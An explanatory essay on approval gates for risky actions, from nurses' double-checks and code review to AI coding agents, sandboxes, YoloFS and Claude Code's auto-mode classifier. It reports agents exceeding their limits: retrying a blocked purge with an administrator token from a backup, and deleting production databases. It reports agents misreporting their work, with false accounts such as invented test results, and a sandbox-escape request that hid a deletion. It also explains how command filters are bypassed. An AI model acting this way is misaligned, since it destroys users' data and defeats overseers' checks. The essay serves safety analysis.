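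Primed checks had no clear association with fewer errors. Few of the required checks were missing, so the comparison group was small and a modest benefit remains possible. When nurses double-checked a dose that the rules allowed them to check alone, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. Perhaps they asked for help because they had a particular doubt, which gave the second nurse something to look for. More careful nurses may also have asked more often, in which case the second check explains less of the difference.

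A simulation suggests that a second nurse can help a great deal in catching medication errors. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking and planted two errors. With single checking, 54% of pairs detected a wrong vial, compared with 100% with double checking. The other error was a wrong dose, which nurses could find only by calculating the correct dose from the patient's weight. Single checking caught it in 9% of pairs and double checking in only 33%, a difference that could be due to chance with about 20 pairs in each group.

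In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double checking reduces errors or harm in practice. This is compatible with the simulation because an independent check may work well even if a rule that requires two signatures does not. Nurses can sign without checking independently.

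### Programmers who approve each other's code

Many software companies require a second programmer to approve each change to their code. Some reviewers approve changes without comment, or so quickly that they can hardly have read them. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) compares parts of three large open-source projects by how often programmers approved their own changes, approved changes without discussion or approved them too quickly for their length. It estimates that parts with poor participation in review had up to five additional defects after release.

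This doesn't prove that careless approval caused the defects, because programmers may pay little attention to the same part of a project both when they write it and when they review it. Silent approvals aren't always careless either, since a reviewer can properly approve many one-line changes in seconds. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 10% of changes at Google alter a single line.

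Reviewers can also read carefully but check the wrong thing. Atlassian's reviewers checked the deletion script's command but not its list of IDs. To check the list independently, they would have had to start from the request to remove an old add-on, work out which IDs that required, and compare them with the list.

An approver may also see a problem and say nothing. The Google book warns that social pressure can make people reluctant to reject a colleague's request, especially a manager's. It also warns that approvers need enough context to judge a request. The Air Force's requirements cover knowledge and reliability, but software usually checks only whether the approver has the right permissions.

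### Where two-person rules last

Two-person rules last most easily where the action is rare and very dangerous and an outside authority insists on them. Nuclear weapons meet all three conditions, and a technician can't abolish the rule just because it slows a job down. Deleting backups meets the first two. A company may delete a whole set of backups only a few times a year, so finding a second administrator is a small inconvenience compared with the possible loss.

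An outside requirement can keep a two-person rule in use without ensuring that the second person actually checks, as happened with the nurses. They gave thousands of doses and nearly always followed the rule in some form, but almost never checked independently, so an inspector who counted signatures would find almost nothing wrong. The hospital's policy kept the second nurse at the bedside, but that nurse could follow it to the letter with less effort than checking the dose again.

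A rule can last even if people have to follow it often. Google has required review of nearly all code changes for many years, although its programmers make them every day. Sadowski and colleagues found that a typical programmer there reviewed about four changes a week and that the median change passed review in under four hours. Google first introduced review to make programmers write code that others could understand, so reviewers gain something from reading a change even if it contains no error. Four reviews a week are also far fewer than the hundred permission prompts that a developer using an AI agent may answer in a day. Requiring a colleague to approve every prompt too would interrupt two people instead of one, and both would have good reason to stop reading them.

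Azure's rule is harder for small teams to apply. It depends on one person running the backups and another controlling the Resource Guard, but a startup may have only one engineer who understands either. The founder could approve the requests but might not recognise a dangerous one. If the engineer holds both accounts instead, requests don't have to wait for the founder, but nobody else checks them. A long recovery period probably protects such a company better than a nominal second approver, because it gives the engineer time to notice a mistake that a knowledgeable colleague would have noticed immediately.

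## Tests of approval gates for AI agents

A person who approves an AI agent's command resembles the second approver under a two-person rule. The agent wrote the command, so the person has to work out what it does before comparing it with what they wanted.

They also have to do this very often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. According to the paper, one request to Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

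As with `python3 setup.py`, the text of a command may not show its effect. Rust programmers run `cargo build` many times a day to build their programs, but the command also runs any build scripts that came with other people's code they use, and one of those scripts could read the user's private keys.

Agents also tend to keep trying after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* says they are designed to look for another path when someone denies a request. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, one agent tried to clear a lock by calling a function that purges a calendar. A gate against destructive operations refused, so the agent tried other credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused seven times, and the purge never ran. Such cases were rare, and the gate had to refuse something in only 5 of 90 steps. Software refuses the seventh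 request as reliably as the first, whereas a person with a 90% chance of refusing each attempt, independently of the others, would let at least one of seven through about half the time.

### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. In 158 cases the agent had done harm. Another 49 reports demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

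A report could have several causes. User review contributed to 105 reports, comprising the 80 automatic approvals and 31 uninformative prompts already mentioned, with a few reports counted in both groups. The language model contributed to 168, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. The harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and applies any guardrails, contributed to 218.

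Many of the harness failures would have happened even with an attentive user. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the shell, so an agent blocked from opening a file with its reading tool could still print it with the shell command `cat`. In 52 reports, a filter allowed or blocked shell commands based on their text. To prevent deletions, such a filter has to block not only `rm` but also `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file.

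Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover. In 68% of the cases where the report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. A user who reviews an agent's work by reading its summary may therefore miss the damage.

Like other incident reports, these leave out the deletions that a prompt stopped, but they show that many of the failures would still happen if users paid closer attention.

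### A filesystem that holds changes for review

The same researchers built YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the user's real files. When the agent changes or deletes something, YoloFS records the change separately, leaves the real files as they were, and shows the agent the files with the change applied. The agent can't commit its changes to the real files. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of everything the agent added, changed or deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them.

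After each command, YoloFS also saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. If `cargo build` deletes a folder, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else.

Undo can't protect a secret, such as a private key, once an agent has read it. YoloFS therefore pauses a program when it tries to open a sensitive file and asks the user whether to allow it. The prompt includes the file's name, and the user's answer can become a rule for that file, whichever command tries to open it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

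In effect, this is soft delete for every file change an agent makes, with one review at the end instead of a prompt before each command.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In one of those 8, a tool that checks code for errors had deleted two files, which Claude considered unusual for such a tool.

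In the other three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took for normal behaviour. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part in the test. A user who commits the changes out of habit would lose the source code, just as they would by approving a prompt out of habit, though they would have a list that named the deleted folder. The test projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing folder was easier to notice than it would be among hundreds of changed files.

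On 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's agent Codex also averaged 0.4, because it ran commands in a restricted environment and asked for approval only when a command needed to run outside it.

YoloFS can hold back changes only to files it controls. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so by sending a request to another company's computers. YoloFS could not have reversed that deletion, though it might have prompted the user for approval before the agent opened the file containing the access token.

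### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the one in Claude Code. The user chooses which files and internet addresses shell commands may reach, and the operating system enforces those limits on the commands and any programs they start. The limits don't depend on the text of the command, so if Ana's home folder is outside the boundary, neither `rm` nor a Python script can delete it.

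A sandbox limits the damage an error can do but doesn't make errors less likely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) treats the likelihood of an error and the damage it can do as the two components of risk. It also reports that the company routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. More access makes an agent more useful but raises the possible damage, so a company can become less safe even as its agents make fewer errors.

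An agent in a sandbox can still delete everything it is allowed to write to. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file tools run outside it, as do MCP servers, which connect the agent to other services.

Sandbox boundaries are hard to set correctly. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox didn't fit the work, and some sandboxes blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor. Harnesses often offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, which brings back the prompt that the sandbox had made unnecessary. In the tests with hidden damage, Codex reported that a command had hit a restriction and asked to run it outside the sandbox so that the task could finish, but its request omitted the fact that the command would delete files. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, repeated offers like this push people to turn the sandbox off altogether.

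Loose boundaries also cause accidents. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

A sandbox therefore suits work that needs few exceptions, such as writing and testing code on a copy of the project with no passwords to live systems. An agent working on the live database needs the access that a sandbox would remove.

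### Approving a plan

Some agents can present a plan before they change anything, so the user answers one prompt instead of many. The plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal. For example, if a user asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), the plan might show that the agent would also delete branches on a server shared with colleagues.

The evidence is thin. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single commands, but that doesn't show whether they catch dangerous steps.

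The agent may also do something the plan didn't mention. Wang and colleagues point out that new subgoals emerge as an agent works, so nobody can list every action beforehand. The agent at PocketOS was working on an unrelated problem when it decided to delete the database, so its original plan would probably have looked harmless.

In 28 of the 290 reports, a user's instruction dropped out of the model's working memory when the harness shortened a long session. An approved plan could be lost in the same way. Plan approval protects against irreversible actions only if separate software checks each action against the plan and stops the agent when an action goes beyond it.

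### Automated review in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start new interactive sessions in this mode, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many actions never reach the classifier. Claude may read and search files without review, and it may edit files inside the project because programmers can inspect those edits with version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, in two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. It reviews the action again, reasoning at length, only if the first decision is to block.

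The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This stops the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and makes the review more like a nurse's independent double check than one done after hearing a colleague's answer. When Anthropic included the explanations and command results, the classifier performed worse on actions that exceeded the user's request. But without them, if Claude cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job ID or invented it.

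The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs and searching for passwords the agent could use. Many of these actions can go ahead if the user clearly asked for them, but a vague request isn't enough, so "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion.

Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can add their own absolute prohibitions, which apply even in bypass mode. Claude Code also has its own version of `rm`'s refusal to delete `/`. No mode automatically approves an `rm` command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical folder, although users of bypass mode can turn off that prompt.

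When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, or stops if nobody is there to ask. The agent that tried the calendar purge seven times would have reached this limit on its third attempt.

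### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. The quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach.

The company also tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any actions that nobody noticed. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through.

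In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's recorded history.

Customer data are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, a session with 26 safe actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Many of the blocks at Gusto could therefore have been useful, or none of them.

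Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious unintended harm appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment with paid testers, the comparison covers people's own projects. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits or done different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. If it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, and 10 in each group were harmful, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm. Anthropic doesn't give the actual totals. Another bias may make auto mode look worse, since its agents work for longer without a break and have more opportunity to do harm in each session.

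### Who should review a change to a live system

Automated review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers and 17% of the 52 real ones. An engineer who has been reading every command carefully could be worse off after handing the job to the classifier. Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for such people and says that auto mode is meant for those who would otherwise skip approval, or for work where careful approval isn't worth the time. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, it recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

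The advice to "review it yourself" is sound if the prompts stay rare, even though the paid testers' catch rate was only 13.6%. An engineer who reviews three changes a week to a live database, and knows what it contains, has a much easier job than the testers did. But if the engineer goes back to manually approving all of a day's work, they will soon review it much as the testers did.

In Claude Code, a user can write an ask rule that requires a prompt for particular actions. Anthropic says these rules take effect before auto mode's classifier sees the action. A team could therefore leave routine work to auto mode and still get a prompt whenever Claude uses the tool that changes the production database. But the rule has to name the right tool, and an agent with database credentials and a shell may have several ways to reach the database.

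Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable because only they know what they want. A user's request may leave out the fact that decides whether an action is safe, and no model can recover information that nobody gave it. The classifier's misses support this, since it usually misjudged what the user had agreed to rather than what the command would do. But the argument supports asking people about their intentions more than it supports asking them about every command. Only the user can answer a question like "Do you also want to delete the branches on the shared server?", and answering it takes a few seconds.

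Wang and colleagues also noted that none of the 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and took this as a sign that people were needed. That evidence quickly became outdated, because Claude Code's auto mode, now its default, does this check.

### Prompts that show the effect

If people are to review a few important actions, the approval prompt should tell them what each action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called `report.csv` and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user cannot see the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

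Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. Those who saw the most detailed kind learned from an added sentence, for example, that an attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
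|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may also have helped, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Stating the consequence didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

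Even the best prompt would be too slow for constant use. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes. People would also probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful.

The statement of an action's consequence has to come from a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that records which files the agent read and what it made from them. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When it was allowed to block actions by itself, one agent's harmful runs fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and its completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. When its records had gaps, the monitor missed many more of the violations that built up over several steps. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study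 doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as automated approvers by showing them the same harmful requests in two forms. The models refused 30% of the requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw a summary that separate software had built from the actual command. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the summary, mostly because the test's placeholder text looked suspicious. The descriptions of harmful requests were deliberately misleading, so an honest but mistaken agent's description might contain more clues. Attackers can exploit any gap between what an approval prompt displays and what the software then does.

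An approval prompt could also show whether the action is reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends this because practitioners already consider reversibility when they decide how closely to check an action.

### Which prompts to keep

When software asks for approval less often, people can give each prompt more attention, but more actions run without review. Kodathala and colleagues modeled this trade-off for an agent under attack, with a simulated user who became more likely to approve after each prompt. When the software asked about everything, 35% of attacks succeeded. When it asked about nothing, 62% did. When it asked only about amounts of money and new payees, 31% succeeded. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions the software no longer asked about and 6 from actions the user approved.

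The imaginary user did much better on the remaining prompts, but the software lost nearly all of that gain by not asking about other dangerous actions. Reducing prompts therefore helps only if the software still asks about the most dangerous actions. The percentages don't predict what real people would do, because the test assumed how quickly the user would tire, and other assumptions changed which policy came out best.

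Choosing which actions should trigger an approval prompt is also hard. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If people disagree this much about which actions are risky, no single list of actions that need approval will suit everyone.

To compare three ways of reviewing an agent's work, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of which are catastrophic and unintended.

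- If a person has to approve all 1,000 and catches 5% of dangerous actions, they stop 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 catastrophes on average.
- If the software asks about only 50 actions, including both catastrophic ones, and the person catches 17%, they stop 0.34.
- If an automated reviewer checks everything and catches 89%, it stops 1.78.

The three catch rates come from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, who caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The example assumes everything else, including the number of catastrophic actions, the number of prompts and that the testers' rates apply to real work. It also assumes that the software always includes both catastrophic actions among the 50 prompts. If it includes only one, the person stops 0.17 catastrophic actions on average.

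The result for people is especially uncertain. At the 60% catch rate in Yan's experiment, someone asked about the right 50 actions would stop 1.2 catastrophes instead of 0.34.

At the 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's employees, the automated reviewer would also block about four of the 998 safe actions. About two of its roughly six blocks would be right. Someone who looked at those six would find danger in nearly a third of them, while someone who approved all 1,000 actions would find it in one prompt out of 500.

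Now suppose that one of the two catastrophic actions is a deletion that somebody notices in time for the user to undo. Even if the reviewer misses the deletion, only the other action can cause a permanent loss.

| Review | Permanent losses if neither can be undone | Permanent losses if one can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| A person approves all 1,000 actions | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| A person approves the riskiest 50 | 1.66 | 0.83 |
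| An automated reviewer checks everything | 0.22 | 0.11 |

If the deletion can be undone, one permanent loss remains even with no review, compared with 1.9 when a person approves all 1,000 actions and none can be undone. The deletion also no longer needs a prompt, so the software can prompt only for the action that nobody can reverse.
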